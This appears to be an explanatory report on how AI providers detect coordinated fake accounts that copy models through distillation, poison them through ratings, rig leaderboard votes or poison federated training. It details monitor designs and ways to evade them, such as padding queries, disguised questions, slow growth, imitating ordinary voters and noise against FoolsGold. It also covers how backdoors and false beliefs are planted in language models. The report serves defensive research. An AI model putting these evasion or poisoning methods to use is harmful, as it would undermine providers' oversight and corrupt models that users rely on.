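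In each campaign, the 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 innocent ones and sent a typical number of queries, about 33 a week each. Khilar compared several kinds of campaign:

- A dataset campaign sends mathematics problems from MetaMathQA, a public collection made for training models.
- A padded campaign sends half such problems and half real chat messages.
- The "least detectable" campaign sends only real chat messages, but half of them resemble mathematics problems, compared with 1.48% of ordinary traffic.
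- A control campaign sends real chat messages picked at random.

### How the monitor finds a group

Once a week, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It turns each query into an embedding and summarises each account's embeddings in a topic fingerprint. The fingerprint has 300 random probes. For each probe, every query becomes an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on its embedding, and the monitor adds up the account's arrows. If 33 queries concern one subject, the arrows point roughly the same way and their sum can approach 33. If the queries are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel and leave about √33, or 6.
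2. It subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of ordinary queries would produce, judging by the previous four weeks. It then rescales the result so that directions in which ordinary queries vary a lot count for less. This leaves a list of numbers that describes how the account departs from normal traffic.
3. It compares every two accounts by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. The results form a matrix with one row and one column per account. A large entry means that two accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction.
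4. It calculates the matrix's leading eigenvector, which gives each account *i* a weight *wᵢ*. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the weights make the sum of *wᵢ* × *wⱼ* × (entry for *i* and *j*) as large as possible. Accounts that depart from normal traffic together get large weights. The smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight becomes the suspect group.
5. It measures how tightly the group's queries cluster on a coarse scale, which picks up shared subjects, and on a fine scale, which picks up near-copies. Unrelated queries score 1 on both. The group's final score is ln(coarse) − ln(fine). A group with values of 30 and 3 gets 2.3, while a group that keeps pasting one template and has values of 30 and 20 gets 0.4.
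6. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all past weeks.

The third step also multiplies each account's list by itself. These products lie on the matrix's diagonal, and they can be so large that one person with a narrow interest outweighs a whole campaign. Suppose a student who asks only about chemistry has the list (0, 4), while three colluding accounts that ask only about mathematics each have (3, 0). If the colluding accounts add ordinary questions as padding, their lists shrink by half to (1.5, 0). The table gives the largest sum that step 4 can reach when all the weight goes to the student or all of it goes to the campaign.

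| Matrix | Student | Campaign | Who gets the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no padding | 16 | 27 | Campaign |
| Plain, padded | 16 | 6.75 | Student |
| Hollowed, padded | 0 | 2 | Campaign |

"Hollowing" removes each account's similarity to itself and scales every account's list to the same length, so that only its direction counts. The student then has nothing in common with anyone, while the three colluding accounts still point the same way. (The full method first subtracts the week's average departure from normal traffic, which the example leaves out.)

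Padding cut the plain monitor's detection rate from 85% of weeks to 21–24%. The hollowed monitor caught padded campaigns in 46–48% of the same weeks. With equally strict thresholds, the plain monitor caught them in at most 2%.

Hollowing also helped against campaigns that put their most distinctive queries in five accounts. The plain monitor flagged those five and none of the other 45, so banning the flagged accounts would have left nearly the whole campaign running. In a later test, the hollowed monitor still flagged about half of the others.

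Khilar also built a multi-group monitor, which scores up to 20 groups instead of one from the hollowed matrix. This matters in larger populations, where several innocent groups may stand out more than the campaign.

### Setting the threshold from past weeks

The monitor needs a threshold that innocent traffic rarely exceeds, which proved hard to set. Khilar set thresholds using early weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks, but these thresholds produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks. People's interests had changed, and some later users had more extreme habits than anyone in the early weeks.

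A common shortcut is to simulate weeks without coordinated abuse by drawing accounts at random from a large pool. This also sets the threshold too low, because it breaks up innocent groups. Thirty students with the same homework all appear in one real week, but random drawing would scatter them over many simulated weeks.

Khilar instead scored whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. With that threshold, the plain monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% in the first set of tests. The procedure didn't work for every detector. One that measured the busiest accounts' share of traffic had a false-alarm rate of 14.2%.

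### Innocent groups set the limit

A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will always find one, because innocent people coordinate too. It can catch a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than nearly every week's most distinctive innocent group. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. The barrier depends only on innocent traffic, so a provider could measure it before any attack.

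In Khilar's simulation with an image classifier, the detector caught every campaign when 20 of 100 accounts colluded and there were no innocent groups. It caught none after Khilar added about one close group of ten innocent accounts per test period. On a concentration scale where unrelated queries score 1, the innocent groups scored between 83 and 159, while the campaigns scored only 26 to 30.

As with timing tests, no improvement in the software can separate a campaign from innocent users whose queries follow exactly the same pattern. Suppose that such an innocent group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and that a detector catches the campaign with probability *d*. It must then react to the innocent group with probability *d* as well, which causes false alarms in at least *d* × π of ordinary weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

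*d* ≤ α / π

If α is 1% and an innocent group with matching queries appears in one week out of ten, the detector can catch at most 10% of campaigns. If the group appears every other week, the limit is 2%. These limits hold for every possible test of the queries, but only if the match is exact. A provider can avoid these limits by finding other evidence that distinguishes the innocent group from the campaign, such as payment data.

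If the match is close but not exact, the provider can wait for evidence to build up. Let *D* be the average evidence per week, measured as the natural logarithm of how much likelier the week's traffic is with a campaign than without one. The best possible test then needs about

ln(1/α) / *D* weeks

For α = 1% and *D* = 0.5, that is about nine weeks. A better disguise that halves *D* doubles the wait to 18 weeks but doesn't prevent detection. This assumes the campaign keeps running in the same way and the weeks are independent.

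A provider can combine evidence across weeks by keeping a running product. Each week it multiplies the product by a factor that is large if the week's score is extreme and that averages no more than 1 when there is no campaign. If the alarm goes off at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee slows detection. With the 320 past samples in Khilar's calculation, one week could contribute a factor of at most about 9.4. Two weeks could bring the product to only about 88, so even an obvious campaign would take three weeks to set off the alarm.

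### How many useful questions can hide

The hardest campaign to detect uses questions that real people already ask and sends the useful ones slightly more often than they do. Khilar calculated how much more often it could send them without being reliably detected, even by an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch.

At 1,640 queries a week, a campaign sends *n* = 19,680 queries in twelve weeks. A share *p* = 1.48% of ordinary queries are useful to someone copying mathematical skill, so the same number of ordinary queries would include about 291 useful ones. By chance, that count varies with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 17. The number of extra useful queries that can stay below detection is about

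√(2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* × ln(1/α)) = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

This is three standard deviations. The allowance grows only with the square root of *n*, so sending four times as many queries hides twice as many extra ones. By this formula, a campaign would have to send about 192,000 queries to get 3,000 useful answers, which would take more than two years at 1,640 a week.

An attacker might also make each account imitate a real user who asks mainly about mathematics. Such users made up 0.25% of accounts in WildChat. At that rate, 100,000 accounts would include about 250 of them, and chance would make the weekly count vary with a standard deviation of about 16. Averaging over twelve weeks reduces the standard deviation to about 4.6, so about 14 colluding accounts could go undetected at a threshold of three standard deviations.

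Actual monitors perform far worse than this. Khilar's least detectable campaign sent about 820 useful queries a week, compared with the 24 that ordinary accounts would have sent, and it still went undetected almost every time. The same theory implies that an ideal monitor watching only the campaign's accounts could recognise that mixture after three or four queries, so most of the difficulty is in finding those accounts.

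### A test on 17 later weeks

Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results from the same 24 weeks, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. So Khilar fixed every setting and ran the monitors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, using thresholds from the 31 weeks before those 17 weeks.

| Accounts added to the traffic | Plain monitor | Hollowed monitor | Multi-group monitor |
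|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Dataset campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Padded campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten innocent accounts running a benchmark | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Three innocent accounts running a benchmark | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The hollowed monitor's result for padded campaigns ranged from 50% to 57% when Khilar repeated the test with different random draws. It rose to 89% with another embedding model and to 96% when the monitor covered all accounts active in a week instead of smaller samples. The two embedding models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

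False alarms were about twice as common as intended. The rates in the table count many overlapping samples from each week, and two or three of the 17 weeks produced at least one false alarm. A simpler scan that counts the queries on each topic caught the least detectable campaign in 10% of weeks, but its false-alarm rate reached 11.3% in other versions of the test.

Innocent users' accounts also had more in common in the later weeks. Khilar measured this by dividing the hollowed matrix's largest eigenvalue (the maximum sum in step 4) by its value after shuffling queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that accounts had no more in common than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider that measures its traffic only once could therefore be relying on an outdated figure within months.

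The least detectable campaign rarely set off an alarm, but the hollowed monitor still scored it higher than innocent traffic, with an AUC of 0.97. Adding up evidence over several weeks might therefore catch it, though Khilar did not test this. Part of the effect arises because Khilar built each account from many people's messages, which left it with less of a favourite subject than any real person has. Random real messages combined in the same way had an AUC of 0.88.

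### What hidden campaigns learned

An attacker gains little by evading a monitor if they learn nothing from the queries, so Khilar used each campaign's questions and answers to train a small student model, SmolLM2-360M. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of 400 school mathematics problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained from 3,000 queries.

| Campaign | Gain | Share of the dataset campaign's gain |
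|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 10.4 | 100% |
| Padded | 7.6 | 73% |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Least detectable | 2.2 | 21% |

Padding wastes some of the attacker's queries. The ordinary questions did not improve the student model's mathematics, so a padded campaign improved the model about as much as an unpadded one half the size. An attacker who can send twice as many queries can make up the difference.

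Khilar used the rewritten campaign to test whether an attacker could invent useful questions that sounded natural. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote 5,000 problems in the style of WildChat users, but only 395 passed a classifier trained to tell the rewrites from real messages. To match real users as closely as possible, Khilar had to repeat some rewrites so often that the campaign was only about as varied as 151 different questions. No detector caught it, and it gained 4.4 points, more than any other undetected campaign. A stronger model would probably write more convincing questions, so 42% is not a lasting upper limit.

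Disguising the queries did not make them less useful when the student model already had the skill. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900. It gained as much from padded or natural-looking questions, apparently because it only had to learn the expected answer format. The companies that Anthropic accused already had capable models, so they might have needed few queries for some purposes. But they sent millions, which suggests that they wanted to learn more than an answer format.

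Even an early alarm may come too late to prevent much of the copying. At 1,640 queries a week, the hollowed monitor typically caught the dataset campaign in its first week, but the student had already gained 8.8 points by then. A weekly alarm of this kind will also eventually go off by mistake, and in a quarter of runs it did so within 16 weeks without a campaign. The running product avoids this, but with the plain monitor's scores it didn't flag the campaign until week three, when the student had gained 12.7 points.

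These measurements are rough. The gain of 2.2 points is about nine problems out of 400, and Khilar trained each student only twice. The answers came from existing datasets and chat records, so the student never learned directly from a stronger model as it would in a real campaign. It is plausible that students learned less from hidden campaigns because those campaigns contained fewer useful questions, but the exact percentages may not hold for larger models or other skills.

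### Fifty accounts among thousands

In the main tests, 14% to 50% of the accounts watched were colluding, but a campaign of 50 accounts would make up only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 active accounts. Khilar built larger populations by pooling accounts from different weeks while keeping the campaign the same size. The detection rates in the table use thresholds chosen after seeing the results to give 1% false alarms, which a real provider could not do.

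| Accounts | Colluding | Plain monitor | Hollowed monitor | Multi-group monitor | Multi-group, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

The plain and hollowed monitors failed because they selected the wrong group. When Khilar gave the plain monitor the 50 colluding accounts, those accounts' score exceeded the threshold in every population. The multi-group monitor's advantage in the table shrank when the threshold had to be set from past data. In populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, Khilar could not get its false-alarm rate below 5%, and at that rate it caught only 3% to 10% of padded campaigns. Khilar found no usable detector for campaigns that made up 2.5% of accounts or less.

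Campaigns may be even harder to detect in real populations of this size. Pooling accounts from a whole year spreads out people who asked about the same homework or news event in the same week, which removes some of the innocent similarity that hides a campaign. Splitting a large population into small samples doesn't help. When each sample contained one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

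Content is much more useful once other evidence has linked part of a campaign. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the colluding accounts and added the 50 accounts most similar to them in the hollowed matrix. This method found 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The test assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for and again set thresholds in hindsight. Still, a provider that had linked 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts through a shared card could use their questions to look for the other 35, even if those used different cards.

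### Slow growth

A monitor that learns from past weeks can learn to treat a campaign as normal. When a dataset campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the hollowed monitor, from 80% to 2% for the plain monitor, and from 89% to 0% for the multi-group monitor.

Keeping a longer history doesn't solve this. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, the campaign's own scores begin to determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history. Comparing new traffic with an old, unchanged sample raised the plain monitor's detection rate from 12% to 44% in the earlier weeks, but the false-alarm rate was then 5.2% because people's interests had changed since the sample was taken. Khilar considers slow growth the most serious threat to every detector in the study.

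### Benchmarks and relays

The monitor flags groups of accounts that share a subject ordinary users seldom raise, whatever their purpose. Khilar designed the plain version to recognise machine-made training questions, which cover one subject without repeating themselves. But in the experiments, the monitor caught campaigns of human-written problems in 94% of weeks and campaigns of machine-generated ones in only 79%, and adding exact repeats reduced detection only slightly.

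A customer who tests a model on a mathematics benchmark from several accounts looks like someone copying the model. In the earlier weeks, the plain monitor flagged such customers in 79% to 80% of cases, compared with only 2% to 7% when the benchmark covered many subjects. False accusations may be more common among API customers than among WildChat's users, because a business often sends thousands of queries about one specialised task. Khilar recommends that people review flagged accounts before a provider acts against them.

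Alibaba's campaign would probably have been easier to recognise because it added the same prompt to every request. In Khilar's tests, placing a fixed template before each mathematics problem raised the plain monitor's detection rate to 94%. Khilar writes that Anthropic used the shared prompt to link Alibaba's accounts, but Anthropic described the prompt without saying that it linked the accounts this way. A provider could also find a prompt like this with a simple text search.

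Khilar's hidden campaigns learned little because they lacked questions that were both useful and natural, but a relay gets a steady supply of them from its customers. If each relay account sent the same mixture of questions as an ordinary user, the α/π limit would apply and no test of the queries could single out those accounts.

Khilar did not simulate relay accounts and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment. A relay account might differ from an ordinary one because it mixes many people's conversations or forwards only the most valuable requests. The control campaign's accounts also mixed messages from many people, and its scores tended to be higher than those of innocent traffic, although none was high enough to set off an alarm. This faintly suggests that mixing could be detectable.

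### Other tests and methods

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, and Khilar's later study of timing reuses the figures without testing them again. Khilar did publish the code and 184 predictions written before the experiments, 74 of which proved wrong. This makes selective reporting less likely, although nobody outside the project recorded when Khilar wrote the predictions.

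Other methods did worse on the same traffic, including the window test from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Khilar also ran Fraudar on a graph that linked accounts to the topics they asked about, and it caught at most 1% of campaigns. However, the two studies agree that avoiding detection makes an attack less effective. Khilar reports that Liu, Guo and Dong found that choosing queries to weaken their detector also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%.

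A provider can also train a classifier to recognise extraction. Khilar tested one that separated dataset questions from ordinary chat, and it caught no campaigns at a 1% false-alarm rate because the accounts that most resembled a dataset were always innocent. The classifier that identified rewritten questions was much more accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.97, but Khilar did not test whether it could detect campaigns. It might catch operators who write questions with a language model, but it would also flag customers who do so for honest reasons.

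Anthropic has an advantage here because it can train classifiers on campaigns it has already caught, including their attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. That figure measures a reduction in data, so it can't be compared with Khilar's detection rates. It also doesn't measure how many campaigns went unnoticed, since a provider can't count the data taken by a campaign it hasn't found.

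## How are fake accounts caught when they try to poison a model?

Fake accounts poison a model by sending it something it learns from, such as a rating or, when many devices train one model together, a change to the model's parameters. They can also vote on public leaderboards, which changes a model's rank and so its reputation. In all three cases, detectors look for accounts whose contributions shift the result in the same direction. They catch crude groups but do much worse when fake accounts imitate honest users or when honest users resemble one another. Poisoning can also take very few contributions, so detectors that rely on volume may miss it.

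### Ratings and reports

Spammers were attacking models through user feedback years before chatbots. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from people who mark messages as spam or not spam. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, spammer groups made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. Bursztein, who worked at Google, did not say how many accounts took part or how much damage they did, but recommended three defences:

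- Limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or give each further example less weight.
- Compare the newly trained model with the old one on the same traffic.
- Keep a fixed set of test cases that a new model must get right before release.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that ratings can also plant false facts in a chatbot. Users can't write a chatbot's answers, so the researchers asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approved the false one when it appeared. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% after, or 65% if the poisoned prompts had also included a question about the animal.

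The effect was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to encourage, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it. With 200 poisoned ratings, the model included a known security flaw in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Training with a different method, DPO, produced much smaller effects for false facts (about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers), although the paper calls them comparable.

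Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the effect of poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned ratings. But Hillel and colleagues tested small open models and trained them on unfiltered ratings. They couldn't test the safeguards that commercial providers may use.

Bursztein's defences would help only partly against this attack. If each account could contribute at most five ratings, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 poisoned ratings, and verifying them by phone would cost about $10 at the average American price. The limit would still be useful because it would force the attacker to create a group of accounts. Lockstep detection or a search for dense groups could find 40 accounts that all approve the same odd claim, with the claim as the shared object.

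A fixed set of test cases might miss the change. The poisoned models scored about as well as before on a general knowledge test, and nobody would think to include a question about an animal that doesn't exist. A provider could instead take its test questions from the ratings. Whenever a group of accounts approves an unusual claim, the provider could ask the old and new models about that claim and compare their answers.

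Not every coordinated attack involves fake accounts. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. If they used their own accounts, a Sybil detector would have been correct not to flag them. Bursztein also warned against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval arranged it, because attackers sometimes boost other people's content to hide their tracks or get an innocent person punished.

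### Votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which later became LM Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

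On a voting-based leaderboard, a model that leads another by 100 points has a 64% chance of beating it. Someone who wants to promote a model must first recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified a chosen model more than 95% of the time from simple word counts. They then added simulated attackers to a record of about 1.7 million real votes.

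| Change in the model's rank | Votes for the model | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs about 65 conversations for each useful vote, because the site chooses the models and rarely picks the target. A provider that records only votes would miss the extra conversations, which are a sign of an attack.

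Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient way to rig rankings. All the ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rating. With 20,000 votes, attackers who voted on every pair raised their models by about 10 places, compared with 4 for those who voted only when the target appeared. The researchers report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but they count every conversation as a vote, so this figure is not comparable with the 696 in the table.

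*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) later reported that better recognition of models further reduced the number of conversations the attack needed, by about 19% in simulations. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that the top models are also so close that removing 0.003% of the votes can change their order.

### Testing how an account votes

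Huang and colleagues proposed a test that compares an account's votes with those of ordinary users:

1. The site uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to cast each of the account's votes.
2. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood *L* of the whole record, then calculates T = −2 ln *L*. Unusual records have a high T.
3. It simulates many ordinary users and counts how many have a T at least as high as the account's.
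4. If fewer than 1% do, it flags the account.

Suppose an account votes on ten pairs of models, and ordinary users choose the favourite in each pair 80% of the time. An ordinary user would choose the weaker model about twice. Only 0.6% of ordinary users would choose it six times or more, so an account that did would be flagged. An account that chose it five times would not be flagged, because 3.3% of ordinary users choose it five times or more.

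An attacker can evade this test, like other tests of single accounts, by splitting votes among many accounts. An account that casts two votes, both for the weaker model, has a 4% chance of being ordinary in this sense and is not flagged. Casting the 696 votes in the table at two per account would take 348 accounts, and verifying them by phone would cost about $90.

An attacker can also imitate ordinary voters. Huang and colleagues' test detected attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Min and colleagues found that if an attacker cast about 20% of its votes normally, the test's detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker still kept more than 85% of its gain in rank.

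Huang and colleagues therefore suggested publishing a slightly altered ranking. Attackers who copy it also copy its errors, which distinguishes them from people who judge the answers. Larger alterations made attackers easier to detect but the leaderboard less accurate. The defence also works only if attackers use the published ranking, so it would miss someone who hires people to judge the other pairs honestly.

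Min and colleagues tested two simpler rules. Suspending accounts that gave the same response 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain for attackers who abstained whenever their target was absent, but attackers who voted randomly instead would evade this rule. The second rule discards surprising votes, whichever account they come from. When it ignored every upset in pairs where the favourite had at least a 70% chance of winning, the strongest attack still gained 6 places, down from 10 under the loosest filter. A serious drawback is that the rule also discards honest upsets, which make up as much as 30% of honest votes in those pairs, so the favourite appears to win every time.

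Raising the cost of each conversation may work better. In Huang and colleagues' model, an attack costs

(*N* / *m*) × price of an account + *N* × price of a conversation + cost of learning to recognise the model

where *N* is the number of conversations and *m* is the limit per account. They put the last cost at $440. For 45,000 conversations with a limit of 100 per account, an attacker would need 450 accounts, or about $117 of phone verifications, for a total of $557 before the cost of solving any CAPTCHAs. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost about $2.20 to prepare, and the total would rise to about $99,000. But Min and colleagues' software could recognise models from prompts it had never seen, so the true cost may be far lower.

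*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) recommends counting only votes from verified, logged-in users, but notes that accounts on one such platform are easy to create. Pooling votes across accounts would be a stronger test. If shared devices or timing linked the 348 accounts in the earlier example, chance could not explain their 696 votes for one model. Neither study of Chatbot Arena tested pooling. The site's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking, so all these results come from simulations.

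### FoolsGold: finding fakes by their updates

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. A server sends each client the current model. The client trains it on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and repeats the process. An attacker who controls many fake clients can dominate the average.

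*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows how fake clients can poison a model. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a different handwritten digit. Adding one fake client that labelled 1s as 7s made the finished model misread 36% of 1s as 7s. Adding a second raised this to 96%, because the two fakes outnumbered the only honest client with images of 1s.

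Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that fakes with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Single updates vary a lot because clients train on random samples of their data, but the totals show a client's general direction.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every two totals. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
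3. It "pardons" clients that resemble a fake by accident. If client *i* has a lower maximum similarity than client *j*, the server multiplies the similarity between them by the ratio of *i*'s maximum to *j*'s when it judges *i*.
4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and scales the results so that the largest is 1.
5. It applies ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5 to each result α and limits the answer to between 0 and 1. This pushes low weights to 0 and high weights to 1.

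For three clients and a model with two parameters, the calculation might look like this:

| Client | Total of past updates | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 4) | 0.28, with C | 0.08 | 1 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.96, with C | 0.96 | 0 |
| C | (3, 4) | 0.96, with B | 0.96 | 0 |

Each total has length 5, so the similarity between B and C is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Pardoning reduces A's similarity to C to 0.28 × 0.28 / 0.96 = 0.08. Subtracting these similarities from 1 gives weights of 0.92 for A and 0.04 each for B and C. Scaling raises A's weight to 1 and leaves the other two near 0.04. The last step makes the weights of B and C negative, so FoolsGold sets them to 0.

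If B and C are fakes, FoolsGold has removed the attack. But if they are honest hospitals with similar patients and A is a lone attacker, the same numbers mean that the attacker controls the model.

### Where FoolsGold works and where it fails

FoolsGold did well in its original tests. It stopped 990 fakes from overpowering ten honest clients in the digit task. In other tests with five fakes, less than 1% of attacked images got the wrong label, even when honest clients had similar data. It did worst against a single attacker, because there was no other fake for it to resemble. In one test on network traffic, it also wrongly penalised an honest client.

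Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold against attackers who knew how it worked. Fake accounts could make their updates look different by adding noise that cancelled out in the average. FoolsGold still caught them if it compared only the parameters that mattered most to the model's predictions. Fake accounts could also withhold their updates whenever these became too similar. At the strictest setting, this took at least ten fake accounts for each opposing honest client, which is expensive only if accounts are expensive to obtain.

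A test on hospital data exposed a larger weakness. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die. The table gives the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk. Without an attack, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.89 for all three methods.

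| Fake clients added to ten hospitals | Median of updates | FoolsGold | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that send the same random update | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 10 trained on records with reversed labels | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 5 that each add strong noise of their own | about 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The median takes the middle value of each parameter, so it fails when fakes make up half the clients. FoolsGold has no such limit, but it failed when five fakes added enough noise to make their updates look less alike than the hospitals' updates, which all reflected similar medical patterns. Within 16 rounds of the attack starting, FoolsGold gave the fakes all the weight. It withstood weaker noise, and the full version might have done better, because Tertulino and colleagues left out the step that compares only important parameters.

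For the identity check in the last column, a licensing body gives each real hospital a digital credential. The server rejects updates from anyone without one and doesn't examine the updates themselves. The check kept out every fake, but it could not stop real hospitals from cheating. When the two largest reversed their own labels, the AUC fell to 0.41. Taking the median after the identity check kept the AUC at 0.89. This combination suits hospitals because they are few and already licensed, but a company that trains on millions of phones has no equivalent licensing body.

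Defences against faulty or malicious clients usually trust similar updates and reject outliers, whereas defences against Sybils treat similarity as a sign of collusion (*ProDiGy*, 2025). *GShield* (2025) trusts similarity, and learns what honest updates look like from clusters of similar ones. An attacker can exploit either assumption, or both at once. *FedGuard* (2025) warns that similarity-based methods fail when some malicious clients send matching updates and others send outliers, and that they weaken when clients' data differ greatly. *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the averaging step as a linear algebra problem, and reports good protection even when most clients are malicious.

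Privacy protection can rule out many of these methods. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update. FoolsGold can't run on such a system because it has to compare individual clients' updates. The server can still control who joins, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes systems that limit the number of new clients per round.

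### Why a few accounts can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model takes about the same number of documents even when the model is trained on more data. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The phrase in their experiments made the model produce gibberish.

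In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers further trained existing models, including in a test where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. More training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

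These documents represented pages collected from the web rather than ratings from accounts, and making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal. The number would be different for other attacks. In *LLM Hypnosis*, for example, 5,000 ratings had only a small effect on open answers. But both studies found that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

This is a problem for detectors that rely on volume. Fifty accounts could supply 250 contributions by making five each. Facebook's timing detector discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts, and Khilar's timing tests on real traffic needed at least ten requests per account in an hour. The extra contributions wouldn't stand out in total traffic either. If a service receives a million independent ratings a week, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is four times the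 250 extra ratings.

Counting ratings by subject works much better. Suppose about 40 of those ratings a week normally concern one medicine, with a standard deviation of about 6. An extra 250 in one week would be about 40 standard deviations above normal. An attacker could spread them over a year, at about five a week, so that no single week looked unusual. But over the whole year the provider would expect 2,080 ratings with a standard deviation of about 46, so the extra 250 would still be more than five standard deviations above normal. A news story about the medicine could cause the same increase, so the provider would also have to check whether the extra ratings came from linked accounts and favoured the same claim.

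The provider has time to check for fake accounts because their ratings have no effect until it trains on them, whereas someone copying a model gets each answer immediately. Checking before training matters most for backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

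## What should a provider do once accounts are flagged?

On a large service, most flagged accounts can be innocent even when the detector rarely makes a mistake, so a provider needs more evidence before it punishes anyone. One way to get it is to delay the suspects' requests at random and watch how other accounts react. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban accounts in large numbers, but the clearest gains they have reported came from protecting their models' reasoning, which copiers want most.

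### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose some of a service's million accounts are colluding and a detector finds 90% of them. The number of innocent accounts it flags depends on its false-alarm rate:

| Colluding accounts | False-alarm rate | Colluding accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 1,800 | 998 | 64% |
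| 2,000 | 0.01% | 1,800 | 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |

The last row shows that a detector gets worse, in this sense, as campaigns become rarer. The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

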